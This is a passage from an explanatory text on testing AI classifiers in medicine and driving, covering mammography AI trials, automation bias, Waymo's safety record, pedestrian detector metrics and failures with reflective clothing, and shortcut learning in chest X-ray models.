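However, not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been plainly missed and another 10 had shown significant but faint signs. The images showed no sign of cancer in 19 cases. Better software or a more careful reader could therefore probably have caught about four in ten of these cancers.

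The harm from a miss also depends on how fast the tumour grows. The next screening may find a slow-growing tumour before the delay has done much harm, but a fast-growing one may have spread by then. A single figure for *C*_miss averages over these cases. A classifier that misses 10 aggressive cancers could do more harm than one that misses 15 slow-growing ones, even though the first has higher sensitivity.

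### One error in thousands of cars

A software error affects every car that runs the same version. Human drivers make many of the same mistakes, but each driver makes them separately. If one driver misunderstands the rule about stopped school buses, the danger is limited to the buses that driver meets.

Waymo had such an error in 2025. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student was still in the road. Waymo identified a software issue that had contributed to the incidents and said nobody had been hurt. Whether the issue was in how the cars perceived the buses or in how they decided what to do, the whole fleet was exposed to it. Federal regulators thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened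 elsewhere, given how far the cars had driven.

Shared software is easier to correct than human drivers, because one update can fix every car. But an update can introduce a new error into every car at once. Shared errors also make some kinds of backup useless. Two radiologists who each miss 10% of cancers would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. The true figure is higher, because radiologists find some of the same tumours difficult. Two copies of a classifier that misses 10% would still miss 10%, because they make the same mistakes on the same scan.

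Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that AI systems may make mistakes with high confidence and less predictably than people do. They had language models particularly in mind, but their advice that hospitals look at what kinds of errors a system makes, as well as how many, applies to image classifiers too. A radiologist who knows that a colleague struggles with dense breast tissue can check those scans more carefully, but it is harder to compensate for a classifier whose mistakes follow no pattern that anyone has noticed.

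### When people rely on wrong advice

Hospitals usually count on a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes, much as Uber counted on its operator. Dratsch and colleagues tested this safeguard by showing radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that they chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the very experienced.

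The drop is startling, but it is measured against scores with correct advice. Correct advice presumably helped the readers, so they might have scored below 80% without any AI, in which case wrong advice did less damage than the drop suggests. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Still, when given wrong advice, even very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong. Warnings may not prevent this. *Responsible Use* also describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

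*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives a fairer measure, because its participants judged X-rays on their own before they saw the AI's decision and a heatmap. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). On these figures, AI that is usually right improves average accuracy.

The students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on examinations that showed disease fell by 3.4 points. The AI's feedback therefore seems to have helped them clear healthy patients while making them worse at finding sick ones. If a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the students may have done more harm with the AI than without it, despite making fewer errors.

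Radiologists can also categorise an image correctly but follow the AI's error when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside false AI estimates of the cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's error. A hospital that checked only how its staff categorised images would miss these mistakes.

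Multiplying the two separate miss rates is therefore an unsafe way to calculate the combined rate. If software misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%, the product is 2%. But if the lack of a flag makes the radiologist less attentive, so that she misses 60% of the cancers the software missed, the two together miss 6%. These numbers are invented, but the experiments give good reason to expect the combined rate to be higher than the product.

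### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, so self-driving cars that hit fewer people than human drivers do could save many lives even if they still made errors. Waymo has published the most data on how the two compare. Its staff led the latest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type, which appeared in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. The company now applies the same methods to many more miles of driving.

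By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company counted 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 it estimated average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes. A standard calculation for rare events gives a range of about 3 to 14 crashes, or a reduction of roughly 85% to 97%.

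The estimate of 93 includes an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without it, the figure would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%. The times at which the cars drive don't seem to explain the result either. In another Waymo paper, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for time and location over 127 million miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds. Empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure, account for part of the benefit in other crashes, but they can't explain a fall in injuries to pedestrians.

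The independent evidence is good for crashes in general but thin for pedestrians. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from an insurance-funded safety institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024. They read the crash narratives to decide which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its pedestrian crash rate was 76% lower, but this was based on a single crash, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 97% lower to 69% higher. Its cyclist crash rate, based on three crashes, was 19% higher, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times the human rate.

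Teoh and colleagues also point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A careful, sober driver is a harder standard to meet. Waymo's record is also for injuries rather than deaths, and the company says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The 93% figure therefore can't be used to forecast a fall in the national death toll.

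### The MASAI trial

The evidence for AI in breast screening is stronger in one respect, because the MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for nearly 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

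| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they met their goal. But the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts of 82 with AI support and 93 without it, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

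The rise in sensitivity is more convincing, but its meaning depends on the formula, which divides the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. With AI this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), and without it 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), which matches the published figures. Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

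In total, about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women were found with AI and 6.8 without it. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, the control group probably had a similar number of cancers, some of them still undetected after two years. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, or some of them may never have caused harm, and those women were treated unnecessarily. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems reasonable, but comparing deaths in the two groups would give stronger evidence.

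MASAI also gives context for the experiments on wrong advice. Its radiologists used real software in a real screening programme, so its results already include any cancers they missed because they trusted the AI too much. Overall, radiologists using AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, with 44% less reading work.

### What an average improvement leaves out

A self-driving system can have a good average safety record and still have a serious fault. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses while the company was reporting that its cars had about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not add to the injury figures, although a child in the road had been in danger.

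A strong average limits how widespread a problem can be. Waymo had 7 pedestrian-injury crashes where it expected human drivers to have 93. Leaving chance aside, any group of pedestrians who are no safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers can account for at most 7 of those 93 expected crashes, or about one in thirteen. But wheelchair users, for example, could easily account for a smaller share than that, and they might face twice the usual risk without much effect on the total. Testers therefore need to measure miss rates for such groups separately.

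Results also vary between places and kinds of crash. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its figures exclude freeways, and none of its main cities gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence about safety on freeways or in snow.

Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began. These results are useful to a hospital that screens similar women with similar equipment. A hospital with different scanners or patients has less reason to expect the same benefit, because these differences may cause a distribution shift.

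## Testing a pedestrian detector before it is used

Waymo's injury figures come from cars that were already carrying passengers, but a company has to test a new detector before that stage, using recorded images, simulations and dummies on a closed track. Its testers decide which pedestrians the detector must never miss, gather images that contain enough of them, choose how to score the detector, calculate the score separately for each group of pedestrians, and repeat the test in poor light and bad weather.

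### Which pedestrians must not be missed

Missing a pedestrian for several frames is dangerous if the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead in the car's lane, but not if they are 80 metres away on the pavement. Feifel and colleagues set the limit at 22 metres, which their braking formula gives for a car at 30 km/h. In their camera images, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at that distance. They therefore count every clearly visible person at least 190 pixels high as *foreground*, and treat these pedestrians as the safety-critical ones.

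This line has to change with the car's speed. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, where an adult would be only about 93 pixels high. Height in the image is also a poor measure of distance for children. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only at about 14 metres, which is too close for a car at 30 km/h to stop in time on a slippery road. At greater distances, the test counts the child as background. Feifel and colleagues expect that adding depth measurements would improve the separation.

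### The standard score and the people it leaves out

Most researchers compare pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a set of annotated street photographs. They usually report results for its "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

A detector's miss rate depends on its threshold, so a single miss rate would be easy to manipulate. Testers instead measure it at nine thresholds, at which the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. They combine the nine miss rates into the *log-average miss rate*, or LAMR:

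LAMR = (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₉)^(1/9)

This is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to low values. If there were only two thresholds, with miss rates of 20% and 5%, the geometric mean would be 10%, while the ordinary average would be 12.5%.

The range of thresholds is better suited to comparing research models than to testing a detector for a car. At ten images per second, one false positive per image means ten every second, and even 0.01 per image means one every ten seconds. No car could brake for all of them, so later stages of its software would have to filter most of them out.

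The bigger problem is which pedestrians the reasonable subset includes. It selects them by height and visibility, regardless of whether they are in danger. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which a group crosses right in front of the car, and the subset leaves out the person directly ahead. A man whose companions cover 40% of his body is excluded, so a detector can miss him without lowering its score. Yet an adult on the pavement some 80 metres away is still about 50 pixels tall and counts in full.

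The excluded people are also the hardest to detect. The published detectors that Feifel and colleagues list had LAMRs of 8.7% to 11.0% on the reasonable subset, but 33% to 53% on people who were less than 65% visible.

### Sorting the errors by how much they matter

Feifel and colleagues propose replacing the single subset with five categories of pedestrian. They sort pedestrians into these categories using images in which every pixel has a label, so they can measure how much of each pedestrian's box contains that pedestrian, other people or objects.

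| Category | Who belongs to it | Number in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible, shorter than 190 pixels | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Partly behind objects such as cars or signs, or cut off by the edge of the image | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Partly behind other pedestrians | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Partly behind both | 130 |

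They also divide false alarms into three kinds. A *scale error* is a box centred on a real person but of the wrong size. A *localisation error* is a box that overlaps a real person by at least 0.25 without matching anyone. Any other false alarm is a *ghost detection*, with nobody near the box. Ghost detections are the most disruptive because they can make a car brake when no pedestrian is there, whereas a badly sized box still marks a real person.

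With these categories they can calculate the LAMR for foreground pedestrians alone. They can also set the nine thresholds by the number of ghosts per image, so harmless duplicates around a real person no longer count against the detector. They trained four network designs 11 times each, for a total of 44 detectors. The table shows the average percentages for each design, and lower is better.

| Design | Standard LAMR | Foreground LAMR | Foreground LAMR, counting only ghosts as false alarms |
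|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

One design has the best average on every measure, but the order of the others depends on the measure. The FPN design is last on the standard score and second on the safety-focused one, while MDLA drops from second to last. These differences are small, since the gap between 1.6% and 2.8% is about four of the 348 foreground pedestrians. The table is better evidence that the standard score ranks detectors badly for safety than that any particular design is safer.

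A car uses a single threshold, so Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. Of the 44 detectors, 37 could find all 348 pedestrians. The other seven each missed one person even at 0.01, the lowest threshold tested. Even the best detector on this measure produced 0.48 ghosts per image at its chosen threshold. The thresholds varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so a good result for one trained network may not hold for the next version.

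Finding all 348 people is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A detector that misses nobody in 348 independent cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 0.9% (3/348), at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is greater, because Feifel and colleagues used the same images to pick the best version of each network and to test it.

The foreground category omits nearby people who are partly hidden. A child stepping out from behind a parked car goes into "environmental occlusion" however close she is, so the safety-focused score excludes her. A carmaker would need another category for such cases.

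### Successive frames fail together

All of these scores come from single images, whereas a moving car's camera records many frames of the same person. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians per frame. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the probability of missing someone in ten consecutive frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Frames of the same person are not independent. The person's coat, the lighting and any car partly blocking the view are nearly the same a tenth of a second later, so the detector is likely to make the same mistake. A detector that always finds 90% of people and never finds the other 10% has a miss rate of 10% per frame, but it misses one person in ten for the car's whole approach.

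Real detectors fall in between. Suppose 2% of pedestrians wear something that makes the detector miss them in 95% of frames, and it misses everyone else in about 8% of frames. The overall miss rate is still about 10%, but the probability that it misses a random pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is 0.02 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.2%. That is more than 100 million times the probability if misses were independent from frame to frame, and nearly all of it comes from that 2% of pedestrians.

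Testers can avoid this mistake by counting encounters with people as well as frames. For each person in a video, they can record whether the detector found them early enough for the car to stop, and the longest gap in detection. They also have to avoid overstating the sample size. Ten frames each of 300 people make 3,000 boxes, but these may provide little more information than 300 boxes would.

### Which people detectors miss

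If the misses cluster in certain groups, the tester needs to find those groups. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) compared eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Five were built to detect pedestrians, and three were versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector. The photographs had labels for the direction each person faced and for 17 points on the body, such as knees and wrists, and whether each point was visible. The researchers used these points to calculate whether the person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent.

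At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The gaps below are differences in miss rate, averaged over all eight.

| Comparison | Extra misses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Legs together rather than apart | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight rather than bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side rather than from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side rather than from the front | 3.0 |
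| A lower-body joint hidden | 21.1 |
| An upper-body joint hidden | 12.2 |
| Part of the head hidden | 4.7 |

People with their legs together were missed about 27% of the time, against 20% for the others. Missing people seen from the side is worrying because people crossing the road usually appear that way. The same groups were still missed more often when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant figures don't explain the differences.

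With this many pedestrians, even trivial differences pass a significance test. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference between two proportions. The average for leg position is 0.16, below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call small. Hiding an ankle or a knee gives about 0.55, a medium effect.

Part of the occlusion effect may come from the scoring. If a parked car hides someone's lower half and the annotator's box covers the whole body, an accurate box around the visible half barely reaches the required overlap of 0.5, or falls short. Some detections that might have made a car brake may therefore count as misses. This would affect general detectors most, if they learned to box only the visible part of a person. The results fit that explanation. A hidden left ankle added 32.7 points to the miss rate of the small general YOLOv12, but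 20.9 points after the researchers had trained it further on CityPersons. It added only 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN, the best detector in the study.

A shortage of training examples doesn't easily explain the gap between straight and bent elbows. Detectors were more likely to miss pedestrians with straight elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the test images. The training images could have had a different mix, and people with straight arms might more often stand in crowds or poor light. The study didn't separate these possibilities.

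The evidence on skin tone, sex and age is more limited. Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and women 1.19% more often than men. The figure for women comes from a recent study that used manual labels for fewer than 5,000 pedestrians per dataset. With 2,500 women, 2,500 men and a miss rate of around 20%, chance alone would often produce a gap of one percentage point. The study also found stronger biases at night.

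For skin tone, Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe the same 2019 work in two ways, as finding a higher miss rate for people with darker skin and as finding 2.8% lower precision for them in low light. These findings differ because precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, so it can fall without the detector missing more people. Precision is also hard to define for one group, because a false alarm doesn't correspond to a person whose skin tone could be recorded. A difference in dim light would be plausible and serious, but a tester shouldn't assume that 2.8% measures how many more people a car would miss.

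### Children and fog in a simulator

Researchers can't send children in front of moving cars, so they often use simulators. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) connected the detector YOLOv5 to a simple braking rule in CARLA, a driving simulator, and changed one condition at a time. With weather and clothing fixed, the detector consistently gave children confidence scores too low to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was fairly stable.

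They then set the fog to 50% and ran five trials for each type of pedestrian. The detector missed the children every time and sometimes detected the adults late. Since it had already been missing children in clear weather, the fog trials can't show how much fog worsens the problem. Five failures in five trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of around 55%. Poor visibility still needs testing, and it has featured in federal investigations of Tesla crashes.

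In one attempted remedy, Bennaceur and colleagues left the detector unchanged but made the car brake gently once the detector's score reached 30%, and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs. In most runs, therefore, the detector must have partly recognised the "missed" child, with a score of at least 30%, but the original braking rule did not respond to that score.

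Further training on 1,000 images of children ended the collisions in the scenarios that had failed before, including those in fog. But those images came from the same simulator, so the detector may have learned to recognize only CARLA's artificial children. The simulator result is also far more extreme than the 1.3 to 1.4 times reported for photographs, so it is best read as a warning to test for children separately.

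### Reflective clothing at night

Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. Automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes reported to the police by 27% overall, but researchers have found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has tested these systems with dummies for years. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyzes data from 5,894 IIHS trials with 212 vehicles. In these trials, cars using low beams at night braked later and slowed less, on average, than in daylight. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, only four of the 2022 models rated at night earned the top grade, and some others barely slowed or didn't slow at all.

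Pedestrians are advised to wear reflective clothing in the dark. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether such clothing also helps automatic braking software. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level that US authorities recommend for crosswalks. They ran up to three trials for each combination, 167 in all.

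The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams on, as published in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An average below 100% means that the car hit the dummy in at least one trial.

| Car and clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
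|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda, white | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda, reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda, white | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda, reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Mazda, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither car slowed in any trial with the strips, regardless of the lighting or which side the dummy came from. More frames and repeated attempts did not change the result, as expected when errors share a cause.

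Reflective strips on a pedestrian's joints are meant to help human drivers, who quickly recognise the strips' movement as a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape, but they say the cause is unclear. Their test measured braking, so it can't show whether the detector missed the dummy, misclassified it, or detected it and then lost track of it.

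The Honda had earned "advanced", the institute's second-highest night rating, in a standard test whose dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that using standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for them, and recommend varying the dummies' clothes.

Later tests found the same weakness in other cars. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four recent sedans for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). At night the cars avoided 60% of collisions, up from none in its 2019 test. When the pedestrian wore the high-visibility clothing used by roadside workers, the cars avoided 95% of collisions by day. At night the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

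The German motoring club ADAC tested six more cars at night, including a Tesla Model Y and Mercedes CLA. Fakti.bg's *ADAC* reports that all six stopped for an adult in a simple reflective vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all for an adult in standard reflective workwear. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes coped when the child wore reflective clothing and a school backpack. ADAC had set each car's speed so that it could stop for a dummy without reflective clothing. The successes with dark clothes were therefore partly built into the test and don't show that the cars detect children as well as adults, but the comparison between outfits is still fair.

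ADAC suspects that the cars' sensors register the person but the software misclassifies the data. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that the club did not establish a specific cause for any car, and that the problem affected both camera-only cars and cars with radar. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* mentions reflectors placed low on the body as the apparent cause. This would fit the American result for strips on the limbs and would explain why a simple vest caused no problem. It doesn't explain why the Honda did not respond to a reflective jacket even under street lights that let it respond to black and white clothes.

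The test results are mixed on whether reflective clothing is itself a problem. One kind improved the Mazda's braking, while another kept the car from braking at all. With street lighting of 20 lux, the Mazda did much better with a dummy dressed in black but slightly worse with one dressed in white. Each combination was tested only a few times, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it judges that being visible to drivers outweighs the risk of a detection error.

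Researchers have also caused such errors on purpose. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and others later printed patterns that hid a person from a detector. Most of this early work used research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested altered signs on commercial cars. Some worked every time against one function of a particular car, but they often failed on other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory, so an alteration meant to hide the sign has to work from the first frame onwards. These tests involved signs, so they are weak evidence about clothing. The ordinary workwear in the IIHS and ADAC tests is a more pressing concern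 because thousands of people already wear it beside roads.

### What a tester can conclude

A tester can identify a failing group without knowing why the detector fails on it. Kidd and Spivey could not explain the Honda's and Mazda's behaviour, but they found that both cars failed to brake at every lighting level they tried when the test pedestrian wore a particular outfit. That finding is enough for a carmaker to start on a repair, or for a regulator to ask for one.

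If the cause of a failure is unknown, however, it is hard to tell which other pedestrians the detector will miss. IIHS had put its strips on black clothing, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether the bright orange or yellow gear of real road workers would cause the same failure. Nobody could tell from their results, and it took further tests on other cars to show that standard workwear causes trouble too.

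Detectors also need to be tested on combinations of conditions. ADAC's six cars all recognised a child dummy in dark clothes and an adult dummy in a reflective vest, but five failed with a child dummy in reflective clothing. A tester who ran only the first two tests might have approved all six cars for both children and reflective clothing.

The number of possible tests grows quickly with each added condition. Kidd and Spivey's two crossing directions, three lighting levels and four outfits make 24 combinations. Adding a child dummy, rain and fog, and four speeds instead of one would raise this to 576, or 1,728 runs per car at three trials each. Engineers can run fewer tests by choosing combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once, which here would take a few dozen combinations at most. These tests would include a child in reflective clothing and a child in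 fog, but could easily leave out a child in reflective clothing in fog.

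## Finding out whether a medical classifier relies on the wrong cue

If a detector misses people in reflective clothing, testing it with that clothing exposes the fault. A fault is harder to find in a classifier that gives right answers for a bad reason, because its test results look good. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients differently from others, so an image can contain clues to the diagnosis that are unrelated to the disease itself. A classifier that relies on such a clue has learned a shortcut, and it may fail at a hospital where the clue is absent or means something else.

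### Scoring 90% without recognising any disease

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave bed, and the machine prints a small marker in the corner of each image. The marker appears on 90% of the images that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. During training, a classifier learns only to report pneumonia whenever the marker is present. The hospital then tests it on 2,000 new images.

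| | With marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia (1,000)** | 900, all reported | 100, all missed |
| **No pneumonia (1,000)** | 100, all false alarms | 900, all correctly cleared |

The classifier classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 images correctly, or 90%, without recognising pneumonia in any of them. The images were new to it, but the marker is correlated with pneumonia in them just as it was in training. A bigger test at the same hospital would only measure this 90% accuracy more precisely.

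At another hospital, where the marker appears on half of the images in both groups, accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. If a third hospital didn't use the marker, the classifier would miss every case of pneumonia there, but its accuracy would still be 99% if only 1% of patients had the disease.

Real classifiers usually combine a shortcut with some genuine signs of disease, so their performance tends to fall only part of the way.

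### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that something close to this example happens with real X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which the hospital used for inpatients too unstable to move. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports also applied the pneumonia label when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

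The researchers measured performance by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A classifier trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the combined images because it could raise its score there by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of the others, which makes the hospital almost as good a clue as the marker in the example. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

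In Indiana, which had supplied no training images, the classifier's AUC was 0.815. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Classifiers trained on one of the two hospitals scored lower in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756, so the fall doesn't show that mixing the hospitals made the classifier worse. But the mixture did make the test at the original hospitals misleading. With thresholds set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the classifier correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia at the original hospitals and 23% in Indiana.

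To test whether the classifier used the hospital as a clue, the researchers built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
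| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier performed at the original hospitals. It performed best in Indiana when the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all. Because the researchers changed only the split of cases, this is good evidence that the classifier used the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana results are too uncertain to say exactly how much the shortcut reduced its performance there.

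Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but removing them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

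Training and using a classifier at a single hospital may not avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without a mistake in 6,254 portable X-rays. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images that the emergency department used a different make of scanner, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

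### COVID-19 classifiers and their mismatched sources

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers in the same way to see what the classifiers would learn. Their first collection combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with the 112,120 NIH images, all from 2015 or earlier. For the second, they chose sources that should have been more alike, taking 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

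On new images from the collection they had trained on, both sets of classifiers had an AUC above 0.99. On images from the other collection, one set scored 0.70 and the other 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, so they lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers had expected the Spanish collection to contain fewer shortcuts, but its images came from different hospitals and years. They also tested explanations for the drop other than shortcuts. Simpler networks did no better. The Spanish cases could also have been harder to classify, because X-rays chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than those of patients who merely tested positive. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

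Careful collection seems to prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that search a dataset for one type of clue at a time. In COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, sharpness and contrast alone helped tell COVID-19 images from the others. The same networks detected no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish COVID-19 images. Pairing those images with another source may therefore have created the shortcut, though it could also have involved something other than sharpness and contrast.

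### Rulers and chest drains

*Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review by Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026), describes a melanoma classifier with a similar problem. It focused on the rulers in photographs instead of the skin, probably because doctors measure the spots that worry them, so rulers tend to appear beside suspicious ones. A surgeon's ink marks around a mole could mislead a classifier in the same way. A person photographing a mole at home would probably use neither, so a classifier that depended on them could miss the cancer.

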